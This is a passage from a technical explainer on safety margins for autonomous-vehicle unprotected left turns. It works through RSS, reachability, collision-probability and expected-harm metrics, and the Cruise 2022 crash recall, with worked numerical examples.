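Whether the driver can brake that hard depends on the car, the tyres and the road. Engineers therefore often divide required deceleration by available braking. The result, sometimes called the brake threat number, reaches 1 when the driver must brake as hard as possible. The table uses two published values for available braking. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* assumes that a human-driven car brakes at no more than 4 m/s². According to slides from the standards body IEEE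 (2022), German rules let an AV assume that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s².

| AV stalls at | Car's distance when braking starts | Required deceleration | Ratio if 4 m/s² is available | Ratio if 10 m/s² is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 30 m | 3.75 m/s² | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 2.5 s | 22.5 m | 5.0 m/s² | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 s | 15 m | 7.5 m/s² | 1.88 | 0.75 |
| 3.5 s | 7.5 m | 15 m/s² | 3.75 | 1.50 |

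The stall at 3.0 s is a certain crash if the driver can brake at no more than 4 m/s², but avoidable if the limit is 10 m/s². Both values are cautious. The 4 m/s² figure is a low estimate of how hard a driver will brake to avoid a crash, while 10 m/s² is a high estimate of how hard a car in front might brake, so the lower value is the appropriate one here. Reaction time matters just as much. If the driver takes 1.5 s to react instead of 1 s, the stall at 2.0 s requires braking at 5 m/s² and the stall at 3.0 s requires 15 m/s².

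With Policy B the AV enters the zone at 7.0 s, after the car has gone, so the car's driver would not have to react if the AV stalled. PET also favours Policy B, but by only 0.4 s. The stall case is a better reason to prefer Policy B, because under Policy A a fault in the AV would create an emergency for the other driver.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Required deceleration rates a situation by how hard a vehicle must brake. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead fixes the braking expected of each party and calculates the minimum distance this implies. Such minimum distances under stated assumptions make up a safety envelope. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They present it as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care, which requires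 drivers to take reasonable precautions against harming others.

The basic case is one car following another. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The smallest safe distance between them is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake),

or zero if that comes out negative. The parameters are:

- ρ, the response time of the rear car.
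- a_max,accel, the hardest that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- a_min,brake, the least braking that the rear car must then apply.
- a_max,brake, the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect of the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, since the front car also moves forward while braking. When the distance between the cars falls below d_min, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car must make a "proper response", which means braking at a_min,brake or harder within time ρ and continuing until the distance is safe again.

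If the front vehicle is stationary and the following vehicle does not accelerate, the formula reduces to vρ + v²/(2a_min,brake), which is the required-deceleration formula solved for distance. *Evaluating the Severity of Safety Envelope Violations* (Como, Wishart and colleagues, 2022) rearranges the safety-envelope formula to give a minimum required deceleration instead of a distance, and compares it with the deceleration the following vehicle's brakes can achieve.

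Under Policy A, the front of the AV enters the zone at 2.0 s, when the oncoming car is 45 m away. The next table gives the distance the oncoming car would need to stop if the AV stopped there. Each row after the first changes one parameter.

| Assumption about the oncoming car at 15 m/s | Required distance | Safe at 45 m? |
|---|---|---|
| Responds in 1 s, does not accelerate, brakes at 4 m/s² | 43.1 m | yes |
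| Responds in 1.5 s | 50.6 m | no |
| Accelerates at 2 m/s² while the driver responds | 52.1 m | no |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² | 52.5 m | no |
| Brakes at 6 m/s² | 33.8 m | yes |

Published parameter sets for AVs vary too. *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users*, a talk by Gassmann (2022), compared sets labelled from conservative to "very assertive". The assertive set has a response time of 0.1 s and minimum braking of 6 m/s², so an AV at 15 m/s would need about 21 m to stop for a stationary obstacle. The very assertive set raises the braking to 10.5 m/s² and allows no acceleration, which reduces the distance to about 12 m.

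### Priority at a crossing

The car-following formula cannot be applied directly to a junction. When positions are measured relative to the main road's lane, a car waiting in a side road can look as if it is moving sideways into that lane, and every driver on the main road would have to slow down for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore take priority into account. A distance at a crossing is safe if the vehicle without priority can still stop before it enters the other's route. It is also safe if the vehicle without priority is closer to the crossing and the other could stop behind it if it braked hard. A further condition, which the calculation below leaves out, compares the ranges of times at which the two vehicles could reach a shared point.

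Suppose the AV in the worked example has a response time of 0.5 s, may accelerate at 2 m/s² while it responds, and then brakes at 4 m/s². With Policy A it can stop short of the zone until about 1.1 s after it starts. The oncoming car is then 58 m away, which is far enough for it to stop under the assumptions in every row of the table. The distance becomes too short at about 2.1 s with the assumptions in the first row, and earlier with those in the rows marked "no". But under RSS the vehicle in front may then carry on, and the one behind, despite having priority, must brake after its response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues summarise this as "right of way is given, not taken". In their example, a car is stuck in a junction against a red light, and a driver with a green light and enough room must still brake for it.

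In the worked example, the oncoming car never brakes and nobody is hurt. A performance function that subtracts d_min from the actual distance fails the run, because the distance was too short for nearly two seconds. One that checks whether the AV gave its proper response passes the run and attributes the fault to the oncoming driver. An engineer who says that a policy "satisfies RSS" therefore has to say which function was used.

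### What RSS proves

The proof is by induction over time. A car starts from a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents contact until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped, and the argument then repeats. A rear car that follows the rules will therefore never run into the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than a_max,brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to several lanes, crossing routes and blocked views, and conclude that no collisions can occur if every road user complies.

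The proof guarantees only that the AV will not cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is impossible to guarantee that an AV among ordinary drivers will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it. The guarantee also covers only driving decisions and assumes that the hardware and software work. The paper treats sensing errors separately, so a policy can satisfy RSS and still drive into a cyclist whom the cameras missed.

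The guarantee also depends on the parameters. If a_max,brake is too low, some real car will brake harder and the proof no longer applies. If it is infinite, the AV must treat every moving car ahead as though it were standing still, and normal traffic becomes impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reasonably leave the choice to regulators, but this means the theorem cannot be used to determine how safe any particular setting is. The setting has to come from data on how people brake and react.

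### Reachable sets

RSS tests whether other road users could respond in time. Reachability analysis does not assume a duty to respond. It computes each road user's reachable set, which is every position they could occupy at each future moment, given limits on speed, acceleration and steering. In the usual form of the test, a planned path is safe if it never touches any other road user's reachable set.

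In the worked example, suppose the oncoming car may brake at up to 4 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At full acceleration it reaches the conflict zone when 15t + t² = 75, at t = 3.96 s. The AV with Policy A clears the zone at 4.0 s, which is 0.04 s too late, so it fails the test even though its PET is 1 s. If the car can accelerate at only 1 m/s², it arrives at about 4.4 s at the earliest, and the same turn passes.

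Policy B does no better if the AV has to fix its whole plan at time zero. The oncoming driver might brake, stop well short of the zone and set off again at any time, so from 3.96 s onwards the AV cannot be sure in advance that the zone will stay empty. A plan to cross between 7.0 s and 9.0 s therefore also intersects the reachable set, and the AV has no provably safe plan for turning, even with only one other car on the road.

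Da (2022), in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety*, argues that the problem is judging a fixed plan. Automated driving systems typically replan about ten times a second, so they carry out only the first tenth of a second of a plan that may run for ten seconds. Da proposes that the planner instead prepare a strategy, with one path for each way the traffic might develop. Each path must avoid a collision in its own version of the future, and two paths may differ only after the AV has had time, allowing for sensor delay, to see which future is happening. Da proves that an AV following such a strategy avoids collisions as long as the real future is among those considered.

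Policy B fits this description easily. The AV stays at the yield point until the car reaches the zone at 5.0 s, moving too fast to stop inside it. Even if the car brakes at 4 m/s², it clears the zone by 5.7 s, and the AV does not arrive until 7.0 s. The assumed limits on the car are the same as before, and the only change is that the AV may use what its sensors detect. Da concedes that an AV that loses its sensors after setting off cannot follow such a strategy and would need a fixed path that avoids everything.

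### The margin function of Hamilton-Jacobi analysis

Reacting to what others do is built into another branch of reachability analysis, which treats the encounter as a game between the AV and its surroundings. It begins with a signed distance l(x), where x now stands for the state of both vehicles at one moment, meaning their positions and speeds. The distance is positive when they are apart and negative when they overlap. The margin function V(x) is the smallest value that l will take from now on, if the AV makes its best choices and the other road user makes the choices that are worst for the AV:

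V(x) = max over the AV's choices, min over the other's choices, of the smallest future l.

If V is zero or more, the AV can avoid a collision whatever the other road user does within its limits, but if V is negative, the other road user can force one. The name comes from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a differential equation that V satisfies in continuous time.

A case with only one decision-maker shows how V differs from a plain distance. Let the AV stand stalled in the zone, and let the oncoming driver, who has now reacted, brake at up to 4 m/s². The car's distance to the zone is s, and after the best possible braking the margin is

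V = s − v² / (2 × 4).

After the stall at 2.0 s, braking starts 30 m away and V = 30 − 28.1 = +1.9 m. After the stall at 3.0 s, it starts 15 m away and V = 15 − 28.1 = −13.1 m. In both cases the vehicles are still many metres apart and l is positive, but in the second, braking can no longer prevent the crash. V therefore follows the convention that a performance function is negative for failure, and it drops below zero before contact.

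V takes a lot of computation to find because the usual method stores it on a grid. With 100 grid points each for the position and speed of the AV and of one other car, the grid has 100⁴, or a hundred million, points. A second oncoming car multiplies that by ten thousand. This growth is one reason to replace the grid with a neural network and learn V by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by receiving rewards.

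Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over a run, so good progress can make up for a near collision. A margin must not average out in this way, and the learning rule keeps the minimum instead. If x′ is the state one step after x, the rule for an AV facing traffic whose behaviour the simulator supplies is

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over the AV's actions of V(x′) },

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes repeated updates settle on a single answer. The network learns that a state is bad if it is bad now or if every available action leads to something bad later. Traffic in the simulator stands in for the worst-case opponent, unless the training includes an opponent that learns to cause collisions.

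The learned margin can be used to train a driving policy by penalising actions that lead to a low V. It can also act as a filter on the road, leaving the policy in control while V is well above zero and switching to a braking or steering action that raises V when it nears zero. In both roles the network only approximates V, so it lacks the guarantee of an exact solution, and the approximation is likely to be poor at an unfamiliar junction. A negative value is a useful warning, but a positive value alone does not prove safety.

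### The occluded left turn

All these margins depend on knowing where the other car is. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) analyses a case in which the AV lacks this information. The AV is waiting at a signal to turn left, and a queue of cars facing it, also waiting to turn left, hides the through lane. Mounting the sensor higher does not always help, because a light pickup truck blocks the view of a lidar (laser scanner) a foot above the roof of an ordinary saloon. Such trucks make up about 20% of the US vehicle market.

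The worst case is a through car just out of sight when the AV sets off. With the 12 m of sight distance mentioned earlier, its driver can stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2a(12 − vρ).

With braking of 4 m/s² and an optimistic reaction time of 0.7 s, the highest safe speed is about 17 mph. Doubling the braking to 8 m/s² raises it to only about 21 mph. At 25 mph, which the study treats as optimistic for through traffic, the required deceleration is about 15 m/s². According to the study, the AV also has no manoeuvre that is safe in the worst case, other than staying where it is.

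*Safety Challenges* concludes that worst-case reasoning in the style of RSS is not a practical solution for such junctions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had addressed this kind of objection in RSS three years earlier. They agree that an AV that assumed a car might be travelling at any speed behind every building could never join a main road, so they let it assume "reasonable" behaviour, including an upper limit on the speed of hidden vehicles. The limit depends on the place and on who has priority, and drivers on both routes must take the blocked view into account.

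Whether RSS permits the left turn depends on the assumed maximum speed of hidden through cars. If they never exceed 17 mph, the turn is safe and the theorem holds. But drivers with priority commonly pass such queues at 25 to 30 mph, so 17 mph is hardly a reasonable assumption. A limit of 30 mph is realistic, but then the AV may not turn. Requiring assumptions to be reasonable excludes absurd cases, such as a hidden car at 100 mph, but does not make this turn both permissible and provably safe. The remaining options are to wait for the queue to clear, to get information by radio from the junction or other vehicles, as the study recommends, or to accept a small probability of a collision.

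### What IEEE 2846 and SAE J3237 define

IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, lists which assumptions about other road users' behaviour a safety model must put bounds on in a set of common situations. Its test for inclusion is whether a behaviour is "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE's slides on the draft define as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate.

One of the situations is an intersection where all road users are visible, for which the sample list on the slides includes bounds on braking, rate of turning and response time. Another is an intersection with hidden road users, for which the list includes bounds on forward and sideways acceleration. The slides give the bounds as symbols, such as a maximum or minimum acceleration, without values, so a developer still has to decide whether to assume that the oncoming driver brakes at 3 m/s² or 6 m/s². The standard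 does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and IEEE states that it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

The 2022 edition remains in force, with two additions. IEEE 3321, a recommended practice published in April 2025, covers how to select the applicable assumptions and how to find and validate their values. An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds further situations and road users. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the amendment's approved draft was on sale and the formal version was due that summer.

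SAE J3237, *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems*, is a recommended practice that defines metrics for how well an automated system drives. SAE, the engineering society whose levels of driving automation are widely used, issued it on 20 August 2025. It cites research linking a metric to safety outcomes where such research exists. It does not describe how to apply the metrics, and it leaves parameter values and thresholds to the user until regulation, research or industry practice supplies them.

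A safety envelope violation occurs when an AV comes closer to another road user than its safety envelope allows. Shinde and colleagues choose this metric for the conflict with oncoming traffic in an unprotected left turn, alongside metrics for traffic-law violations, crashes and slow reactions. An outside observer can compute all four without data from inside the AV. The envelope can come from RSS or from other measures, and *Driving Safety Performance Metrics Development and Validation* includes time to collision (TTC) and PET among safety-envelope metrics. Two companies could therefore both report "no safety envelope violations" on the same turn after measuring different things against different limits.

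A count of violations also does not show how large each one was. Como's *Operational Safety Assessment Methodology Framework* (2022) therefore scores the severity of each violation and treats intersections separately, including the case of an AV turning left in front of another car.

### Whether worst-case margins make the AV too timid

Critics of worst-case margins say that an AV that always keeps them will hardly move. Da describes an AV stuck behind a slow vehicle in the next lane because that vehicle might change lanes, and *Safety Challenges* compares a safety guarantee that ignores traffic flow to advising an AV never to leave the garage. This objection is serious for a left turn, because an AV that waits too long blocks the cars behind it and may tempt their drivers into worse manoeuvres.

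For a single oncoming car in full view, the added delay is moderate and depends on the parameters. Suppose the AV turns only if the car could still stop before the zone when the AV enters it, 2.0 s after starting. The car then has to be 30 m further away at the start than the required distance in the RSS table. The smallest acceptable gap is about 4.3 s if the car brakes at 6 m/s² and 5.5 s if it brakes at 3 m/s². Even without this rule, the AV needs 4.0 s to clear the zone. In random traffic with a car every 3 s on average, about 24% of gaps are longer than 4.3 s and 16% are longer than 5.5 s, so the AV would decline an average of about three or five gaps, respectively, before turning. Passengers would notice the delay, but the AV would be far from stuck.

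RSS is also less conservative than its reputation suggests, because it assumes that the other driver will brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the rule that an AV must never make anybody slow down, arguing that an AV following it would block traffic. Under RSS, an AV may start a turn that requires the oncoming driver to brake at the agreed rate. Many people would call that pushy, and a performance function that contains only an RSS margin would not penalise it.

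The charge is much more justified against a fixed plan that avoids the full reachable set, as the one-car example shows. Da's strategies answer it in principle. Da also reports that in simulations, including unprotected left turns, a planner built on these strategies was safer and negotiated better with other vehicles. However, these simulations tested Da's own method, and the result still needs testing with real drivers, who may behave in ways the planner did not consider.

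Where its view is blocked, an AV must either wait or give up the worst-case safety guarantee, and better planning cannot remove that choice. Human drivers routinely proceed without such a guarantee. An AV that waits is following its instructions, so anyone who finds the wait unacceptable has to specify how much risk would justify ending it.

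## Margins measured as probability and severity of harm

An AV that turns without a worst-case guarantee accepts some risk, which can be measured as a collision probability. During a run, this is the chance that the current turn will end in a collision, given what the AV's sensors have detected so far. The failure probability, by contrast, covers many runs in all the traffic the AV will meet. Expected harm combines the collision probability with how severe the collision would be.

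### Collision probability within a run

The software predicts several futures for each road user and gives each future a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. It then plays the AV's plan against every future and checks whether the outlines of the vehicles ever overlap. The collision probability is the total weight of the futures in which they do:

P(collision) = sum of w_k over every future k that contains an overlap.

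The table applies this to Policy A at time zero, with invented weights. The last column shows what happens if the AV starts half a second late and clears the zone at 4.5 s instead of 4.0 s.

| What the oncoming driver does | Weight | Car reaches the zone at | Overlap with Policy A? | Overlap if the AV starts late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds 15 m/s | 0.80 | 5.0 s | no | no |
| Brakes at 1 m/s² | 0.12 | 6.3 s | no | no |
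| Accelerates at 1 m/s² | 0.06 | 4.4 s | no | yes |
| Accelerates at 2 m/s² | 0.02 | 3.96 s | yes | yes |

The collision probability is 2% for Policy A and 8% for the late start. Each future counts once, however long the overlap lasts, because adding up the probabilities of overlap at every tenth of a second would count the same crash many times.

Each additional road user multiplies the number of combinations. A second oncoming car with four possible futures brings the total to 16, and a pedestrian with four brings it to 64. Software therefore often samples futures at random and estimates the probability of an overlap as the share of sampled futures that contain one. Suppose the oncoming car's acceleration is constant within each sampled future but varies between them, following a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The car reaches the zone before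 the AV has left it if its acceleration exceeds 1.875 m/s², which happens in about 3% of sampled futures.

With the same bell curve, Policy B looks worse if its plan is fixed at time zero. The AV then collides with any car that brakes steadily at 0.86 to 1.48 m/s², so the collision probability is about 13%. The calculation therefore has to let the AV respond within each future, as Da's strategies do.

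### Expected harm

A collision probability treats a scraped bumper and a fatal crash alike. Expected harm multiplies the weight of each future by the severity of the collision in it:

expected harm = sum of w_k × S_k,

where S_k is zero if future k contains no contact. Severity can be the impact speed, the square of that speed (which is proportional to the collision energy) or the chance of an injury at that speed.

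Suppose an AV has two ways through a junction. It can edge past a stationary car, with a 5% chance of scraping it at 2 m/s, or cross ahead of an oncoming car, with a 0.5% chance of an impact at 15 m/s. For the last row of the table, assume that the scrape seriously injures someone in 0.1% of cases and the impact in 10%.

| Measure | Edging past | Crossing ahead | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
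| Collision probability | 0.05 | 0.005 | edging past |
| Probability × speed | 0.10 | 0.075 | edging past |
| Probability × speed squared | 0.20 | 1.125 | crossing ahead |
| Serious injuries per million turns | 50 | 500 | crossing ahead |

Including severity reverses the ranking of the options, but only if severity rises steeply enough with speed. Multiplying collision probability by impact speed still ranks the option that injures ten times as many people as better. Injury risk is the most meaningful of the three metrics because it measures harm directly, but it requires crash data for each type of impact.

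The severity also has to be calculated for the same predicted future in which the collision occurs. In the first table, the oncoming car hits the AV only if it accelerates at 2 m/s², and by then it is travelling at almost 23 m/s. Using its current speed of 15 m/s would understate the harm.

Designers must also choose whose harm to count. If two vehicles lock together on impact, the velocity of vehicle A changes by m_B/(m_A + m_B) times their relative speed, where m_A and m_B are the two masses. When a 2-tonne car and a 20-tonne lorry collide at a relative speed of 15 m/s, the car's velocity changes by 13.6 m/s and the lorry's by only 1.4 m/s. If an automated lorry's severity measure covered only its own occupants, it would give this crash a low severity.

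Because more harm is worse, the performance function g must subtract the expected harm from a limit, so that g is negative when the expected harm exceeds that limit.

### The McGill estimator for occluded junctions

*Probabilistic Risk Metrics for Navigating Occluded Intersections* (McGill, Rosman and colleagues, 2019) estimates the risk from traffic that an AV cannot see. Worst-case reasoning had left an AV with a blocked view no safe way to turn. In the paper's main example, a car turns left out of a side road at a junction without traffic signals, crossing one lane to join another. The method also works for merges and roundabouts.

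Their estimator does not track individual cars. It divides each lane into short segments and estimates how likely each segment is to contain a car. The inputs are:

- the layout of the lanes, including the distance d from each segment to the junction;
- the rate at which cars arrive, and their average speed v and its spread;
- the segments hidden from view, and the sensors' error rates in the visible ones;
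- the attentiveness of other drivers, λ_a;
- the distance d_s that another car needs to stop comfortably;
- the time t_c that the turning car needs to clear the junction.

For each lane segment, the estimator uses sensor readings and the movement of traffic along the lane to update the probability that a car is there. In the trials, cars entered a lane with a probability of 5%. The sensors were assumed to detect a real car 85% of the time and to report a car in an empty segment 5% of the time. Starting from 5%, one reading that shows an empty segment lowers the probability to 0.8%, and one that shows a car raises it to 47%. The estimator cannot make this correction for segments hidden from the sensors.

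The next step is the probability of an incident if a segment does contain a car:

- 1 if d is less than d_s, because the driver cannot stop comfortably;
- 0 if d is greater than v × t_c, because the turning car will have gone before the other arrives;
- exp(−λ_a(d − d_s)) in between, because a more distant driver has more time to notice the turning car.

The estimator multiplies the two probabilities for each segment and sums the products over all segments and lanes. The total, r, is the expected number of incidents if the car goes now. It is never lower than the probability of at least one incident, so it is a cautious estimate of that probability, and the two are nearly equal when the risk is low. Incidents include near misses, hard braking and uncomfortably small gaps as well as collisions, so r is not a collision probability. It also has no severity term.

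The car may go when the risk r is below a limit, which was 0.02 in the trials. A single hidden segment within the stopping distance contributes 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which exceeds the limit, so the car creeps forward until it can see more of the road. Once it has entered the junction, it can speed up to clear it in time. McGill and colleagues based the limit on traffic flow, so that the car would not wait indefinitely, rather than on how much harm is acceptable.

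The estimator was tested on one-tenth-scale cars turning left into a stream of six others, with parts of the road artificially hidden. For comparison, a simpler controller started the turn as soon as it detected a large enough gap. The table gives the share of turns completed without contact.

| Traffic speed and gap rule | Risk estimator | Gap rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m/s, 0.2 m gap | 90% | 70% |
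| 0.5 m/s, 0.2 m gap | 70% | none with other cars nearby |
| 0.5 m/s, 0.6 m gap | 70% | 80% |

With the small gap setting, the simpler controller, the gap rule, did not account for cars that might be hidden and did badly in slow traffic. After a change to one number, it did better than the estimator. Overall, the estimator succeeded in 77% of 30 turns and the gap rule in 75% of 20. Since 75% is the average of 70% and 80%, the gap rule's overall rate seems to leave out the trials in which it never succeeded.

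The estimator's lead was larger when a human operator controlled the speed and the system could intervene, with 17 successful turns out of 20 compared with 13. Chance could easily produce this difference in so few trials. An unaided expert completed 18 out of 20 but took about 10 s per turn, while the estimator driving alone took about 6 s. The method is a clear way to reason about hidden traffic, but these trials do not show that it is safer than a well-chosen gap.

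### Learned policies with a risk term

McGill and colleagues wrote their risk formula by hand and used it to control a car. More recent studies train a driving policy by reinforcement learning and include the predicted risk in the training.

Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, predict one future for each surrounding vehicle, assuming it keeps its speed and rate of turning. They enlarge the vehicles' outlines by 20% to 50% to allow for prediction errors, then add a cost for each predicted moment when the outlines overlap. The cost is proportional to the AV's own speed, which serves as a rough severity term. This is an odd choice for a left turn, because the cost is zero when the AV has stopped in the path of a fast oncoming car.

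A neural network learns to predict the cost that will follow from each action. If the predicted cost exceeds a limit, the software adjusts the acceleration and steering in up to 50 small steps to try to bring the cost within the limit. The policy also uses an attention mechanism, a network component that learns which surrounding vehicles matter most.

Leng and colleagues ran 500 simulated left turns at a junction without signals, among vehicles that started at 6 to 10 m/s. The full policy collided in 2.8% of the turns, compared with 17.4% to 38.4% for four other learned policies. They also tested versions that lacked the risk term, the attention mechanism or both.

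| Version | Collisions | Ran out of time | Completed turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 20.4% | 0.4% | 79.2% |
| Risk term only | 13.2% | 2.6% | 84.2% |
| Attention only | 4.8% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Both | 2.8% | 1.4% | 95.8% |

Most of the improvement came from attention. Adding the risk term cut collisions by another 2 percentage points, but the share of turns that ran out of time rose by 1.4 points. Much of this further reduction therefore came from the AV freezing where it would otherwise have crashed, which is still preferable.

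Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, replace the constant-motion prediction with a learned one. Several networks predict what the traffic will do next, and repeat the prediction to allow for the vehicles reacting to one another. The risk of an action is

risk = 0.9 × predicted cost + 0.1 × uncertainty,

with both terms scaled from 0 to 1. The uncertainty term combines the randomness of traffic with the disagreement between the networks, so an unfamiliar situation counts as riskier. An action with a predicted cost of 0.02 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 0.068, whereas one with 0.05 for both scores only 0.05. The result is therefore a penalty and not a probability of harm. In the left-turn test every collision has the same cost, whatever its speed.

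In simulated left turns at a junction without signals, the policy succeeded in 98% of turns and collided in the other 2%, in both moderate and dense traffic. A standard learned policy without a risk term collided in 1% of turns in moderate traffic and 8% in dense traffic. These figures come from evaluation during training, and the results in dense traffic varied considerably between training runs. Hu and colleagues also tested a left turn with pedestrians crossing, where their policy had a higher success rate than the other learned policies and ten licensed drivers using a driving simulator.

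Both studies used only simulation. Software generated the other drivers' behaviour, so a policy could learn to predict that software well without being able to predict human drivers.

### Why the prediction matters so much

The bell curve for the oncoming car's acceleration, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², gave Policy A a collision probability of 3%. If the standard deviation is 0.5 m/s² instead, the probability falls to about 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000. The vehicles, the road and the plan are the same, but the estimated risk is more than 300 times lower because the software's prediction of the other driver's acceleration is less uncertain. A sample of 1,000 futures would probably contain no collisions, in which case the software would estimate the risk as zero.

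Engineers can test predicted probabilities against what happened. If the software repeatedly predicts a 10% chance that a driver will brake, drivers should brake on about 10% of those occasions. This check works for common behaviour but is harder to apply to the rare behaviour that collisions depend on. Checking a probability of 1 in 11,000 takes many times 11,000 comparable turns, and a software update during that time can change the predictions.

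The prediction also has to depend on the AV's own actions. An oncoming driver who would hold a steady speed past a waiting AV may brake if it pulls out. Software that ignores this reaction will overestimate the risk of turning, but relying on it too heavily will lead the AV to pull out in front of a driver who is looking at a phone and may not brake in time.

### The Cruise crash of June 2022

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes a crash in San Francisco on the night of 3 June 2022. A driverless Cruise car began an unprotected left turn while an oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the Cruise car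 stopped in the junction. The other car then left the right-turn lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. *Cruise Updates Software in 80 Robotaxis After Crash* (Hope, 2022) reports that the crash injured two people.

The car's lane was good evidence that it would turn right, but its speed was evidence against a turn. At 40 mph (18 m/s), a right turn with a radius of 10 m would require a sideways acceleration of about 32 m/s², roughly four times what ordinary tyres can provide. The driver would have had to slow to about 20 mph before turning, so a turn became less likely as the car got closer without slowing.

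Cruise stated that the software had to choose between two risks and took the one with less potential for a serious collision. A simple model shows how weighing severity in this way can lead to braking even when the predicted turn is unlikely. Let p be the probability that the car turns right. Assume that continuing leads to a front-end crash only if the car turns, that braking leads to a crash only if it goes straight, and that the front-end crash is three times as harmful as the other. Taking the harm of the less severe crash as 1, the expected harm is 3p for continuing and 1 − p for braking, so braking is better whenever p is above 25%. This includes p = 40%, when the car will probably go straight and hit the braking AV.

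The crash alone therefore does not prove that braking was the wrong decision at the time. That depends on the probability the software should have given to the right turn, and the recall filing contains no probabilities. According to the police report, the other driver was most at fault. Fault matters in a blame-based model such as RSS, but it does not settle whether braking was wrong, because a collision probability has to include drivers who speed and use the wrong lane.

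After the crash, Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and reduced the area where its cars operated. On 6 July it released an update that improved the software's predictions, including in conditions like those of the crash, and then gradually reintroduced the turns. Cruise determined that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision, but the filing includes no test results to support this.

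The recall covered the earlier software on 80 vehicles. Cruise called its filing voluntary, and its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) says the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had suggested it. NHTSA said the law required the filing, according to the news report *GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash*. NHTSA's description of the defect included both an incorrect prediction and a slow reaction to the other car's change of path.

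Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns before the update. A policy that collided in 2% of turns, like the one Hu and colleagues trained, would have collided about 2,500 times over the same number of turns. The comparison is rough, because Cruise counted only incidents of this kind and the simulated traffic was deliberately difficult, but it shows that simulated collision rates of a few per cent are far too high for a fleet on public roads.

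Hard braking can also cause a crash from behind. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into hard braking by Cruise vehicles, and Cruise later acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* that unexpected braking could increase the risk of a rear-end collision with a closely following vehicle. The recall covered 1,194 vehicles, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). To compare braking with continuing, an AV's software therefore has to predict the movement of the vehicle behind as well as the one coming towards it.

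## Adding smoothness, comfort, traffic rules and progress

An AV that waits indefinitely at the yield point does well on nearly every margin described so far. An AV that turns hard enough to throw a passenger against the door can also do well, because distances, times and collision probabilities don't measure comfort. Engineers therefore add other terms to the score. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms in published work into safety, comfort, progress and compliance with traffic rules.

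These papers study the reward function, which scores a policy while it learns. A performance function scores the finished policy, but designers have to choose and combine the same terms for both. Much of the evidence on how this goes wrong comes from reward functions.

### Acceleration and jerk

Passengers feel both acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Most comfort terms limit one or both, but the published limits differ widely.

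*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier comfort limits. Hoberock surveyed research on public transport in 1976 and put acceptable longitudinal acceleration at about 1.1 to 1.5 m/s², and he thought passengers unlikely to accept jerk above 2.94 m/s³. On Swedish trains, Förstberg (2000) found a 50% comfort threshold at a lateral acceleration of 1.18 m/s² and a jerk of 0.6 m/s³, but the thresholds depended on how the signals were filtered. ISO 22179, a standard for adaptive cruise control, allows braking of 3.5 to 5 m/s² depending on speed, but gives no empirical basis for these values.

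Recent studies of automated driving mostly take strict limits from earlier literature. *Impact analysis of cooperative perception on the performance of automated driving* associates comfort with jerk below 1 m/s³ and acceleration below 2 m/s². *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) uses limits of 1 m/s³ and 1.25 m/s², and *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets the jerk limit at 0.9 m/s³. By contrast, nuPlan, a benchmark in which a policy drives through recorded city traffic, allows a longitudinal jerk of 4.13 m/s³.

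De Winkel and colleagues tested the link between jerk and discomfort. They seated 23 people, with their eyes closed, in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform. Each person felt 136 short pulses of motion, with peak accelerations up to 2 m/s² and peak jerks up to 15 m/s³, and gave each pulse a number for discomfort. Discomfort rose with acceleration, as expected. But people rated pulses with higher jerk as more comfortable, the opposite of the assumption behind jerk limits.

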